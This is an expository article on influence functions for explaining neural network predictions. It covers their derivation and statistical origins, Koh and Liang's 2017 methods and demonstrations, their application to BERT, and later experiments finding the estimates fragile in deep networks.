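# Influence functions for explaining neural network predictions: the 2017 promise, the finding of fragility and the revival in large language models

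## What an influence function measures and how it is derived

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its training examples were given slightly more or less weight. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, mainly to find data points that a result depended on too heavily. In machine learning, it is one method of training data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. For example, if a spam filter lets a spam message through, an engineer can use an influence function to rank the training emails by how much each one contributed to the mistake.

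*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought the method to neural networks. By 2021, experiments had found its estimates unreliable in deep networks. From 2022, researchers revived it for large language models, with more efficient computations and a different interpretation of the estimates. Most of the dispute over the method stems from a derivation about half a page long and the assumptions it needs.

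### Training and the leave-one-out question

A model is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. A straight line through a cloud of points has two, a slope and a height; a large language model has billions. Write θ for the whole list of parameters and z₁, …, zₙ for the training examples, each of which is typically an input paired with the right output. The loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on example z, so smaller is better. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

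R(θ) = (1/n) [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

Let θ̂ stand for the parameters at the minimum.

With a single parameter, the slope at the bottom of such a curve is zero and the second derivative is positive. With many parameters, the slope becomes the gradient, written ∇L, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The second derivative becomes the Hessian, written H, which is the square table (matrix) of second derivatives of R, with one entry for every pair of parameters. It describes the curvature of the average loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move in any given direction.

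The query, q, is the input and output whose prediction someone wants to explain. The leave-one-out effect of a training example z is the exact change that deleting z from the data and retraining the model makes to the prediction on q, measured here by the loss L(q, θ). Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that measuring this effect for all n training examples means training n more models. This is easy with sixteen rows of economic data but impractical with a network that takes weeks to train once.

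### The derivation

The way round the cost is to stop treating an example as either present or absent, and to give it an adjustable weight. In the average R every example has weight 1/n. Now add a little extra weight ε to the example z, and minimise

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The new minimum, θ(ε), equals θ̂ at ε = 0. At ε = −1/n, the extra term cancels z's share of the average, so θ(−1/n) is what training without z would produce. (The remaining sum is still divided by n rather than n − 1, but rescaling a function does not move its lowest point.) The influence function is the rate at which θ(ε) changes with ε at ε = 0. Extrapolating from θ̂ in a straight line at that rate gives an estimate of θ(−1/n) without retraining.

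To find the speed, start from the fact that the gradient is zero at a minimum. This is the first-order condition:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

For small ε the new parameters lie close to the old ones. Write Δ = θ(ε) − θ̂ for the difference, and replace each gradient by its straight-line approximation around θ̂, which is the old gradient plus the second derivatives times the step Δ:

∇R(θ̂) + HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ̂) + ε ∇²L(z, θ̂)Δ ≈ 0

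Two of the four terms can go. The first is zero, because θ̂ minimises R. The last contains the product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, and so shrinks much faster than the others as ε approaches zero. That leaves HΔ ≈ −ε ∇L(z, θ̂), and multiplying both sides by the inverse of the Hessian (with one parameter, this is plain division by the second derivative) gives

Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

It remains to get from the parameters to the query. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by its own gradient times the change in the parameters:

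change in L(q) ≈ −ε ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The raised T means that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The influence score of z on q is this expression without the −ε in front:

S(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Without the minus sign, a positive score means that adding the example lowers the loss on the query, and deleting it raises that loss by about S/n. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same convention and call examples with positive influence proponents and examples with negative influence opponents. Koh and Liang keep the minus sign, so in their formulas a positive number marks an example that raises the test loss when given more weight. Researchers have never settled on one convention, so it is easy to read a table of results backwards.

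### What each factor does

The query gradient shows which directions in parameter space matter for this particular prediction. A training example can move the model a long way and still score zero on a query, if it moves the model in directions that don't affect the query's loss. Each training example therefore has a different influence score for each query.

The training gradient measures how strongly an example still pulls on the parameters after training. If the model fits an example almost perfectly, the example's gradient is close to zero, and so is its influence score for any prediction. In logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no classification, the size of an example's gradient is the size of its input multiplied by the probability the model gives to the label other than the recorded one. A spam email that the filter classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence gets a factor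 of 0.001, while a mislabelled email can get a factor near 1. Koh and Liang note that this is how outliers come to dominate the parameters.

The inverse Hessian is the least intuitive part and causes most of the difficulty later. Koh and Liang describe it as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. A single example can move the parameters a lot in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because the rest of the data hardly constrain them there. It cannot move them far where the loss curves steeply, because even a small step makes the model noticeably worse on the rest of the data.

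One can put numbers on this. It is always possible to choose perpendicular axes in parameter space along which the Hessian acts as a single number, the curvature λ in that direction (its eigenvalue). If a₁, a₂, … are the components of the query gradient along these axes and b₁, b₂, … those of the training gradient, the score is

S(z, q) = a₁b₁/λ₁ + a₂b₂/λ₂ + …

Suppose both gradients have a component of 1 along each of two directions, one with curvature 100 and the other with curvature 0.1. The first adds 0.01 to the score and the second adds 10. The flattest directions can therefore account for most of the score, and errors in estimating their curvature also change it the most. If the second direction's true curvature were 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would add 20.

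### Four numbers

A simple example is a model with one parameter that predicts the same number θ for every observation. With the loss L(x, θ) = ½(x − θ)², the value of θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, which is 4 for the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The gradient for an observation x is θ − x, and the second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1.

The gradient for the 10 at θ = 4 is −6, so the parameter moves at a rate of +6 per unit of extra weight on that point. Removing the 10 means setting ε = −1/4, which gives a change of −1.5 and a predicted mean of 2.5. The true mean of the remaining values, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the predicted change is in the right direction but only three quarters of the true size.

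The missing quarter comes entirely from the term that the derivation dropped as too small. The formula uses the curvature of the full dataset, which includes the deleted example's share. Subtracting that share reduces the curvature from 1 to 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, and −1.5 divided by 3/4 is −2, the true change. For the mean of n numbers, the predicted change is (θ̂ − x)/n and the true change is (θ̂ − x)/(n − 1). The true change is larger by a factor of n/(n − 1), which is 1.33 for four numbers and 1.001 for a thousand, so the error vanishes as the dataset grows.

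The query is a new observation with the value 1. The model predicts 4, so the query's loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3.

| Example removed | Influence score | Predicted change in the query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
| 2 | 6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | −18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The sizes of the scores are rough, but their order is correct, which is enough for many purposes. The four scores also add up to zero. This holds for any query, because the training gradients cancel at a minimum. Giving every example the same extra weight therefore leaves the minimum where it was. A score compares an example with the rest of the data and doesn't measure how much the model learned from that example.

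The estimate can fail outright for a different query. Suppose the new observation is 3. The model's prediction of 4 gives a loss of 0.5, and the formula predicts that removing the 10 will lower this loss by 1.5, to below zero, which is impossible for a squared error. In fact the mean moves from 4 to 2, which is equally far from 3, so the loss does not change. The formula uses straight-line approximations for both the parameters and the query's loss, and here the second approximation causes the error.

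### Origins in statistics

*The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Jaeckel, 1972), an internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories, contains the idea of making a small change in weight. The ordinary jackknife estimates how much a statistic would vary from sample to sample by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing. Jaeckel proposed instead to give the observation "only slightly less weight than the others" and to take the limit. For an estimate that makes a sum of terms, one per observation, equal zero, he derived the rate of change as minus the observation's own term divided by the average derivative of all the terms. When the terms are slopes of the loss, this is the formula above for one parameter. Jaeckel also gave the next term of the expansion, which for the four numbers improves the predicted mean from 2.5 to 2.125.

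Two years later Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, used the same kind of derivative to study robustness, meaning how little an estimate shifts when a few observations are bad. The mean does poorly because its derivative, x minus the mean, grows without limit as x does. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that in least-squares regression, which fits a line or plane by minimising squared errors, one outlier can likewise move the parameters arbitrarily far.

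Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, measured how far the least-squares estimate moves when one data point is deleted, and gave an exact formula that requires only one regression, on the full data, instead of n + 1. The true change in the parameters equals the influence function's estimate divided by 1 − v, where v is a number between 0 and 1, now usually called the leverage, that grows as the point's inputs lie further from those of the other points. For the mean, v is 1/n, which again gives the ratio n/(n − 1). In a regression with p parameters, the leverages add up to p, so the average v is p/n. The influence estimate is therefore good when examples greatly outnumber parameters, but it can be very bad for an isolated point. At v = 0.9, the true change is ten times the estimate.

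One of Cook's two examples, a dataset of economic figures from 1947 to 1962, shows why such a measure is useful. The regression fitted 1956 worst, after allowing for each point's expected error. But the most influential year was 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, which a search for badly fitted points would have missed. Dropping it would have moved the estimate to the edge of its 35% confidence region. Cook and Weisberg (1980), in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, then used an empirical influence function to build methods for detecting influential cases, both singly and in groups, and tried them on a cloud-seeding experiment in Florida.

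The example in that paper had 24 observations and 10 parameters, and the tool suited problems of this size. The squared loss of a full-rank linear regression is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, which a formula finds exactly. The Hessian is a ten-by-ten table. If the approximation looked doubtful, the statistician could delete the case and refit the model. The tool only had to flag cases, which the statistician would then look at to decide whether they belonged in the data. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and no formula gives the minimum of the loss.

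### What the derivation assumes

Koh and Liang give the standard textbook derivation, which they call "not fully rigorous". It assumes that the parameters minimise the average loss and that this loss is twice differentiable and strictly convex.

Writing θ(ε) assumes that the loss has a unique minimum that moves smoothly away from θ̂ as the weight changes. If the loss has many minima, retraining may end in a different one, and the measured difference then includes a change that has little to do with the deleted example. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that even the random seed of a training run can significantly affect an example's influence, which cannot happen when training can end at only one minimum.

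The term ∇R(θ̂) dropped out because training had reached the minimum. If training stops early, this gradient is not zero, and further training would move the parameters even with the data unchanged. Close to a minimum this is a mild problem, since Koh and Liang calculated that the discrepancy is roughly the same for every example.

The influence formula requires the loss to have positive curvature in every direction at θ̂. If a direction is perfectly flat, inverting H means dividing by zero. Negative curvature, where the loss has a maximum at θ̂ along that direction instead of a minimum, is in one way worse, because the division still works but gives that part of the score the wrong sign.

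Finally, the change must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate. Removing one example in a million is normally a small enough change, but removing the observation 10 from the sample of four was not, and neither is removing a large group. Koh and Liang left open how to estimate the effect of a subpopulation, such as all the patients from one hospital. Linear regression meets every condition except this last one, for which Cook's exact formula corrects. By contrast, a deep network's loss is not convex, its training often stops before reaching a minimum, and it may have more parameters than training examples.

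## The 2017 case for influence functions in neural networks

Koh and Liang saw two obstacles to using influence functions in machine learning. The formula needs second derivatives that take a lot of computation, and neural networks violate its assumptions of smoothness and convexity. They addressed the first obstacle with methods from numerical optimisation. They were more cautious about the second, claiming that approximate scores "can still provide valuable information" where the theory does not hold. ICML (2017), one of the main machine learning conferences, gave the paper its Best Paper Award.

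### Computing scores without the Hessian

With n training examples and p parameters, forming the Hessian H takes on the order of np² operations, and inverting it takes another p³. For a million parameters, the inversion alone takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. But the influence score requires only the product of H⁻¹ and one particular gradient, called an inverse-Hessian-vector product, not the full inverse.

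It matters which gradient one picks. Starting from the training examples would mean a separate solve for each of them. Koh and Liang start from the query and compute

s = H⁻¹ ∇L(q, θ̂)

Because the Hessian is symmetric, the score of any training example z is sᵀ∇L(z, θ̂). Scoring 55,000 training examples takes one solve and 55,000 gradients instead of 55,000 solves. Each new query requires computing a new s.

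To find s without writing down H, they rely on a technique from Pearlmutter (1993), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*. To multiply the Hessian by a vector v, one can take a small step of length r along v and see how much the gradient changes:

Hv ≈ [∇R(θ̂ + rv) − ∇R(θ̂)] / r

This version loses precision because it subtracts two nearly identical lists of numbers. Pearlmutter instead differentiated the gradient calculation with respect to r. That gives Hv exactly, takes about as much computation as one more gradient, and avoids building the p-by-p table.

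Koh and Liang used two methods to find the solution s from products Hv, which are quick to compute. The first, conjugate gradients, turns the inversion into a minimization problem. With v now standing for the query's gradient, the function ½tᵀHt − vᵀt has the gradient Ht − v, which is zero exactly where t = H⁻¹v. The method moves towards that point, choosing each new direction so that it doesn't undo the progress made along earlier ones. A complete solution can take p steps, but Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, found that far fewer steps already make good progress, and that early steps can deal with the directions of high curvature. Stopping early is a drawback for influence scores because it tends to leave the flat directions unfinished, and those directions can dominate a score.

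Each step of conjugate gradients also goes through the entire training set. The second method, LiSSA, avoids this. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, designed it to train convex models faster. It uses a series for the inverse:

H⁻¹ = I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …

Here I is the identity matrix, which plays the part of the number 1. For a single parameter with curvature 0.5 the series is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which adds up to 2, or 1/0.5. Multiplying the series by v and cutting it off after a number of terms gives a simple recursion that starts from s₀ = v:

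sⱼ = v + (I − H)sⱼ₋₁

At each step, LiSSA replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example. The draws are independent and each sampled Hessian equals H on average, so the result is noisy but correct on average. Agarwal and colleagues worked with linear models, for which Hessian-vector products are especially simple. Koh and Liang used Pearlmutter's technique to extend the recursion to neural networks, and averaged several runs to reduce the noise.

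The series converges only if the curvatures are positive and not too large. If a curvature is negative, the terms grow without limit. To keep the curvatures from being too large, one first scales the loss down until none of them exceeds 1. The series still converges slowly in directions where the curvature is small. For a curvature of 0.01, the correct inverse is 100, but the first hundred terms add up to only 63, and it takes about five hundred to reach 99. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient.

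LiSSA's user must also choose the scaling, the number of steps and the number of examples per draw, and for years there was little guidance on how. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, derived settings from the largest curvature and the sum of all curvatures, for a version of the Hessian with no negative curvature. They showed that the recursion can fail to converge if the draws are too small, even when the scaling is right. They found the minimum size to be modest, and for Mistral, a language model with seven billion parameters, they recommend at least 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per draw and 2,000 steps.

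### Damping

Koh and Liang handled directions with zero or negative curvature by damping. They replaced H with H + δI, which adds a positive constant δ to every curvature value. A direction with curvature λ then contributes ab/(λ + δ) to the score instead of ab/λ, where a and b are the components of the two gradients along that direction.

Suppose both gradients have size 0.1 along a direction, so their product is 0.01, and the damping is also 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used.

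| Curvature | Contribution without damping | Contribution with damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.91 |
| −0.005 | −2 | +2 |
| −0.012 | −0.83 | −5 |

Damping hardly affects the steep direction, but it cuts the contribution of the nearly flat one to less than a tenth. In the third row it reverses the sign. The resulting +2 depends on the damping chosen (0.02 would have given 0.67), and the derivation gives no true value to compare it with, because the trained parameters don't sit at a minimum along that direction. In the last row the damping is too small to cancel the negative curvature, so the sign stays wrong and the contribution grows sixfold. Klochkov and Liu note that researchers observe negative curvature in practice, and that it isn't necessarily small.

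Koh and Liang justified damping by replacing the loss near the trained parameters with a bowl-shaped approximation, which amounts to penalizing large parameter changes. A damped score therefore estimates the effect of removing a training example under that penalty, which differs slightly from the leave-one-out effect.

The choice of the damping δ can greatly affect accuracy. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, measured accuracy by the linear datamodeling score. This involves retraining the model on many random subsets of the data and predicting each retrained model's output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. In one of their tests with conjugate gradients, raising δ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score. The best settings varied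 between datasets and models. Finding them by trial and error normally means retraining hundreds of models, which influence functions were meant to avoid, so Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to choose δ without retraining.

### Tests against retraining

Koh and Liang first tested influence functions using logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model had 7,840 parameters and was trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and found the 500 training images with the largest influence scores, positive or negative. They then retrained the model without each of these images in turn. The actual changes in the test image's loss closely matched the predicted changes.

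LiSSA was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 steps, which used fewer draws than there were training images. A single run was noisier but still identified the most influential images. This model satisfies the assumptions of the derivation, so the test mainly confirms that the computational shortcuts work.

Koh and Liang used a model trained to tell 1s from 7s to show why the inverse Hessian is worth including. When they left it out of the scores for a test image of a 7, every 7 in the training set appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images cannot be negative. In fact many of the training 7s were harmful because the model treated them as very different from the test image, and a search for the most similar training images would have missed them.

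The next test used a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the boundary. The loss falls linearly until m = 1, where it has a kink, and is zero after that. Its second derivative is zero on both sides of the kink, so it contains no information about how close an example is to the kink, and the influence formula greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples.

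Koh and Liang kept the trained SVM but computed the scores with a slightly smoothed hinge. For the 100 most influential examples, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.95, and 0.91 with a much smoother hinge. The hinge's kink resembles those in ReLUs, the piecewise linear units in many neural networks, and Koh and Liang suggested smoothing such kinks in the same way. They did not test this on a deep network, since the only one they checked against retraining already used smooth units.

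That network was convolutional, the usual type for images, with seven sets of convolutional layers. To make repeated retraining faster, they trained it on a tenth of MNIST and gave it only 2,616 parameters, about a third as many as the logistic regression had. It had not converged after 500,000 training steps, since another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian had some non-positive curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes in the query's loss had a correlation of 0.86.

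This was the main evidence that influence functions work outside convex models, and it is weak. The network was tiny even for 2017, and the correlation covers only the images with the largest scores. Correlation also measures only how well the points fit a straight line, so it can be high even if the predictions are consistently too small or too large.

The retraining method also favoured influence functions. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the already trained parameters for 30,000 steps (a warm start) instead of retraining from the initial parameters (a cold start). A warm start tends to keep the network near the solution at which they had computed the scores, while a cold start is more likely to lead to a different one.

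### What the scores were good for

Koh and Liang's best-known demonstration compared two classifiers that told dogs from fish, trained on 900 photographs of each. One was an SVM that compares images by their pixels, and the other was Inception v3, then a leading image network. They chose a photograph of a fish that both classified correctly and asked which training images were responsible for each prediction.

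Influence functions showed a difference between the SVM and Inception that accuracy on the test photograph could not have revealed. For the SVM, influence decreased with distance in pixel space. Similar-looking fish mostly helped and similar-looking dogs mostly hurt, so the SVM was roughly matching the photograph to similar pictures. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images suggested that it had learned the distinctive features of clownfish, and some of its most helpful training images were dogs.

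However, Koh and Liang had frozen all of Inception except its top layer. The frozen layers turn each photograph into a fixed list of 2,048 numbers, and the layer they trained is a logistic regression on those numbers. This makes the loss convex, which avoids the main difficulty of applying the formula to deep networks. The example shows that influence scores can provide useful information about features a deep network has already learned, but not that they can trace how training produced those features.

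In the second demonstration, Koh and Liang introduced an error into the training data and then looked for it. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, from 20,000 records with 127 features each. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. The model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set.

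Influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the cause of the error. The four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The one who had not been readmitted pushed the prediction toward the correct outcome, and the other three pushed it toward the wrong one. The model's coefficients did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the feature marking a child.

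In the third demonstration, Koh and Liang trained a spam filter on about 4,100 emails, again using logistic regression. They flipped the labels of a random tenth of the emails, then simulated a person checking the emails in order and correcting any wrong labels. They ranked the emails by their influence on themselves, S(z, z), which estimates how much the loss on an email would rise if that email were left out of the training data. This ranking needs no test set. Checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that the model fitted worst, and the result held over 40 repetitions. This is the strongest of the three demonstrations because it measures the method's success against an obvious alternative that takes less computation.

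Koh and Liang also showed that the same calculations can help an attacker alter training data so as to change a model's predictions.

### Small changes and large ones

Koh and Liang acknowledged that "influence functions depend on the model not changing too much". In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested the estimates on large groups of examples, using logistic regression on five datasets. They built 1,700 groups per dataset, each containing from 0.25% to 25% of the training examples. For most groups, they chose examples that were alike in some way, so that removing the group would change the model substantially.

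The predicted effects were often far from the actual effects in size, and usually too small. But their order was nearly right, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, so they can still help someone who only wants to know which hospital's patients or which annotator's labels matter most. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which this pattern fails, so it depends on properties of real datasets that they could not fully identify.

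Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, returned to the dog and fish photographs. They trained a logistic regression on the same kind of Inception features and removed groups of up to 5% of the 1,800 images. The standard formula underestimated the effects of removal unless the model had strong regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. It did so because the 2,048 features outnumber the images, so removing even one image can noticeably change the curvature. They corrected most of the error by dividing each example's estimate by one minus its leverage, as Cook's formula does for linear regression.

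### The move to language models

Other researchers adopted the method quickly. By 2019, Koh and colleagues could cite applications to confidence intervals, bias in models and people's trust in predictions. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) applied it to BERT, a language model that researchers then commonly adapted to classify text. They used it on sentiment analysis, which here meant deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

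The computation required limited what they could try. They trained on only 10,000 examples per task and froze the first eight of BERT's twelve layers. The other four layers still had roughly 28 million trainable parameters, about ten thousand times as many as the convolutional network of 2017. With LiSSA, scoring all 10,000 training examples for one query took about ten minutes on one graphics processor. They set the damping to 0.003 because LiSSA then converged in a reasonable time, a reason with no direct bearing on accuracy.

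Han and colleagues also used the scores to investigate a known shortcut in the inference task. Models tend to conclude that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear there. For sentence pairs from a dataset built to expose this shortcut, the most influential training examples, both helpful and harmful, tended to be pairs whose two sentences shared many words. The pattern was about equally strong whether or not the model had concluded that the second sentence follows, and about five times weaker for ordinary sentence pairs. When they inserted a "not" into the second sentence, this pattern weakened sharply and training examples containing negations became more influential. They warned that such a pattern is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model relies on a shortcut.

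To check the scores themselves, they removed a tenth of the training data at a time, retrained the model and measured how its confidence in its original prediction changed. They repeated this with five random seeds.

| Training examples removed | Change in confidence, film reviews | Change in confidence, inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive scores | −6.00% (±1.12) | −11.62% (±2.09) |
| Most negative scores | +0.17% (±0.50) | +2.01% (±1.44) |
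| Scores closest to zero | −1.30% (±0.54) | +1.01% (±0.97) |
| Random | −1.67% (±0.54) | +0.13% (±1.07) |

They concluded that influence functions behave "reasonably and reliably" for BERT. The first row supports this conclusion, since removing the examples with the most positive scores lowered confidence far more than removing random ones. The evidence for negative scores is weaker. For film reviews, removing the examples with the most negative scores changed confidence by an amount indistinguishable from zero, although this differs from the drop after random removal. For inference, the effect is not clearly different from that of removing random examples.

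Han and colleagues also did not test whether removing examples chosen by a simpler ranking, such as similarity to the query, would lower confidence as well. Because they removed a thousand examples at once, the test gives little information about any single score. The total effect can go in the predicted direction even if many of the individual estimates are wrong.

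## The experiments that found the estimates fragile

Koh and Liang had compared individual scores with retraining on only one neural network, which had about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) ran the same test on networks with up to 25.5 million parameters. They concluded that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep ones. They presented the work in May 2021 at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences.

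Basu and colleagues used Koh and Liang's method. They removed training examples one at a time, retrained the model, and correlated the predicted changes in the query's loss with the actual ones. They preferred rank correlation because people mostly use influence scores to rank examples. It is 1 when the predictions put the examples in the right order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

### A network small enough for an exact Hessian

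The first experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements per flower. The network was small enough for Basu and colleagues to compute its Hessian and invert it exactly, which ruled out errors from an approximate solver. They trained the network for 60,000 steps, and for each flower they removed, they continued training without it from those parameters for another 7,500 steps. The query was the test flower with the highest loss, and the comparison covered the top sixth of the training examples.

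For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. Weight decay penalises the squared size of the parameters, which adds the same constant to every curvature. Damping has a similar effect but changes only the formula, whereas weight decay also changes the function that retraining minimises. Weight decay therefore creates a definite minimum along a direction that the data leave flat, and the formula and retraining both place it at the same point. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so Basu and colleagues had to add damping of 0.001, and the predicted parameter changes were then far from the true ones.

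Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the rank correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, and the drop was considerable by eight layers. Beyond five layers, the formula was poor at predicting which examples would move the parameters furthest. More weight decay helped in deeper networks. In one case, increasing it from 0.03 to 0.075 raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA's estimate made the results only slightly worse, though the loss of accuracy grew with depth.

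Basu and colleagues partly blamed the curvature of the loss, because its largest value rose as they added layers. But large curvature cannot be the whole explanation, because doubling the loss of every example doubles both the curvatures and the gradients, which leaves the predicted parameter change the same. A straight-line approximation loses accuracy when the curvature changes quickly as the parameters move. Koh and colleagues had derived an error bound for a closely related estimate in convex models, and it depends on this rate of change and on the smallest curvature, but not on the largest.

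A later replication also casts doubt on the trends with width and depth. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) ran the Iris experiment 50 times for each size of network. The largest curvature again rose with width and depth, but neither width nor depth had a statistically significant effect on the rank correlation. They point out that the original paper reported no statistical tests. Their procedure differed from the original in that they retrained only the top layer and tested the 40 training examples with the highest loss. They confirmed that regularisation improves the estimates, and found that the estimates became much less accurate with larger networks and image datasets.

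### Image networks

Basu and colleagues next tested Koh and Liang's setting, a small convolutional network trained on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the scores of the 100 top-ranked training images correlated well with the results of retraining, as Koh and Liang had found. Without weight decay, the correlations were poor for every query.

The correlations were also poor, even with weight decay, for 100 training images around the 30th percentile of the scores. This is less damaging than it looks, because the scores of those images hardly differ and a little noise in the retraining is enough to change their order. The spread between queries is more worrying, since with the same network and training the rank correlation ranged from 0.92 for one query to 0.38 for another.

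For the main comparison, they trained six architectures on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. LeNet is an early convolutional network, here with 44,000 parameters. VGG and ResNet are families of much deeper networks, and the number in each name is the number of layers. The table shows the ordinary (Pearson) correlation for the test image with the highest loss.

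| Network | MNIST, with weight decay | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with weight decay | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.41 | not tested | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

The MNIST results with weight decay support the paper's title, since the correlation falls from 0.95 for the small network to 0.24 for ResNet-50. The CIFAR-10 results fit it less well. Four of the five networks scored above 0.6 with weight decay, and VGG13 scored about twice as high as it had on MNIST, the easier dataset. Basu and colleagues suggest that networks of similar depth are less over-parameterised on CIFAR-10, meaning they have less spare capacity, but they did not test this.

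Weight decay did not always help either. On CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all did better without it, and their rank correlations were also higher. Basu and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.001 for every architecture, and they acknowledge that different networks may need different values.

They also tested an image whose loss was in the middle of the range. They describe the drop in correlation on CIFAR-10 as marginal for most architectures, but with weight decay, the Pearson correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.45 for LeNet, from 0.64 to 0.25 for ResNet-18 and from 0.46 to 0.24 for ResNet-50. A likely reason is that an image the model already handles well has a small gradient, so removing one training example barely changes its loss and noise makes up more of the measured change.

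The results were worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. A ResNet-18 reached a Pearson correlation of 0.15 and a rank correlation of 0.11 over several queries, compared with 0.91 and 0.78 for the small MNIST network over eight queries.

The last test used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet's 1.2 million training images. Basu and colleagues picked two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and removed each of the 50 top-ranked training images in turn. They retrained for two more passes through the data, about 5% of the original training time. All the correlations were below 0.15.

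As a check, Basu and colleagues then trained the original model for two more passes without removing any images. The loss on the fox test image fell by 0.679 from 2.634, about a quarter, and the loss on the gila monster rose by 0.066 from 0.081, about four fifths. Removing one of 1.2 million training images is unlikely to have an effect as large as this extra training did. The low correlations could therefore come from bad estimates, from a bad ground truth or from both, and the researchers themselves questioned whether leave-one-out retraining can provide a reliable ground truth at this scale.

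### How far the design supports the conclusion

The main comparison uses two queries per architecture. The small network's rank correlation varied between 0.38 and 0.92 depending on the query, so a gap of that size between two architectures could also come from the choice of query. The image with the highest loss may also differ between networks.

Each correlation also comes from only 40 training images. If these are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.08 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.24, and about 0.17 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.46. Forty images are therefore too few to show that ResNet-50 did better on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, or that VGG13 did better without weight decay. The difference between the small network and ResNet-50 on MNIST is too large for this kind of sampling error to explain.

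The test covered only the 40 training images that the formula ranked highest. It would have left out any image with a large true effect but a score near zero, so the correlations don't measure how many important examples the method misses.

The influence estimates were checked against a warm start, meaning retraining that began from the trained weights, which ran for only 6% of the original number of steps. Basu and colleagues compared this method with retraining from scratch and found that both gave similar correlations. Epifano and colleagues doubt that it is valid for larger models. When they retrained a network on MNIST, the loss on the query jumped sharply instead of settling, and they concluded that the network had left its original minimum.

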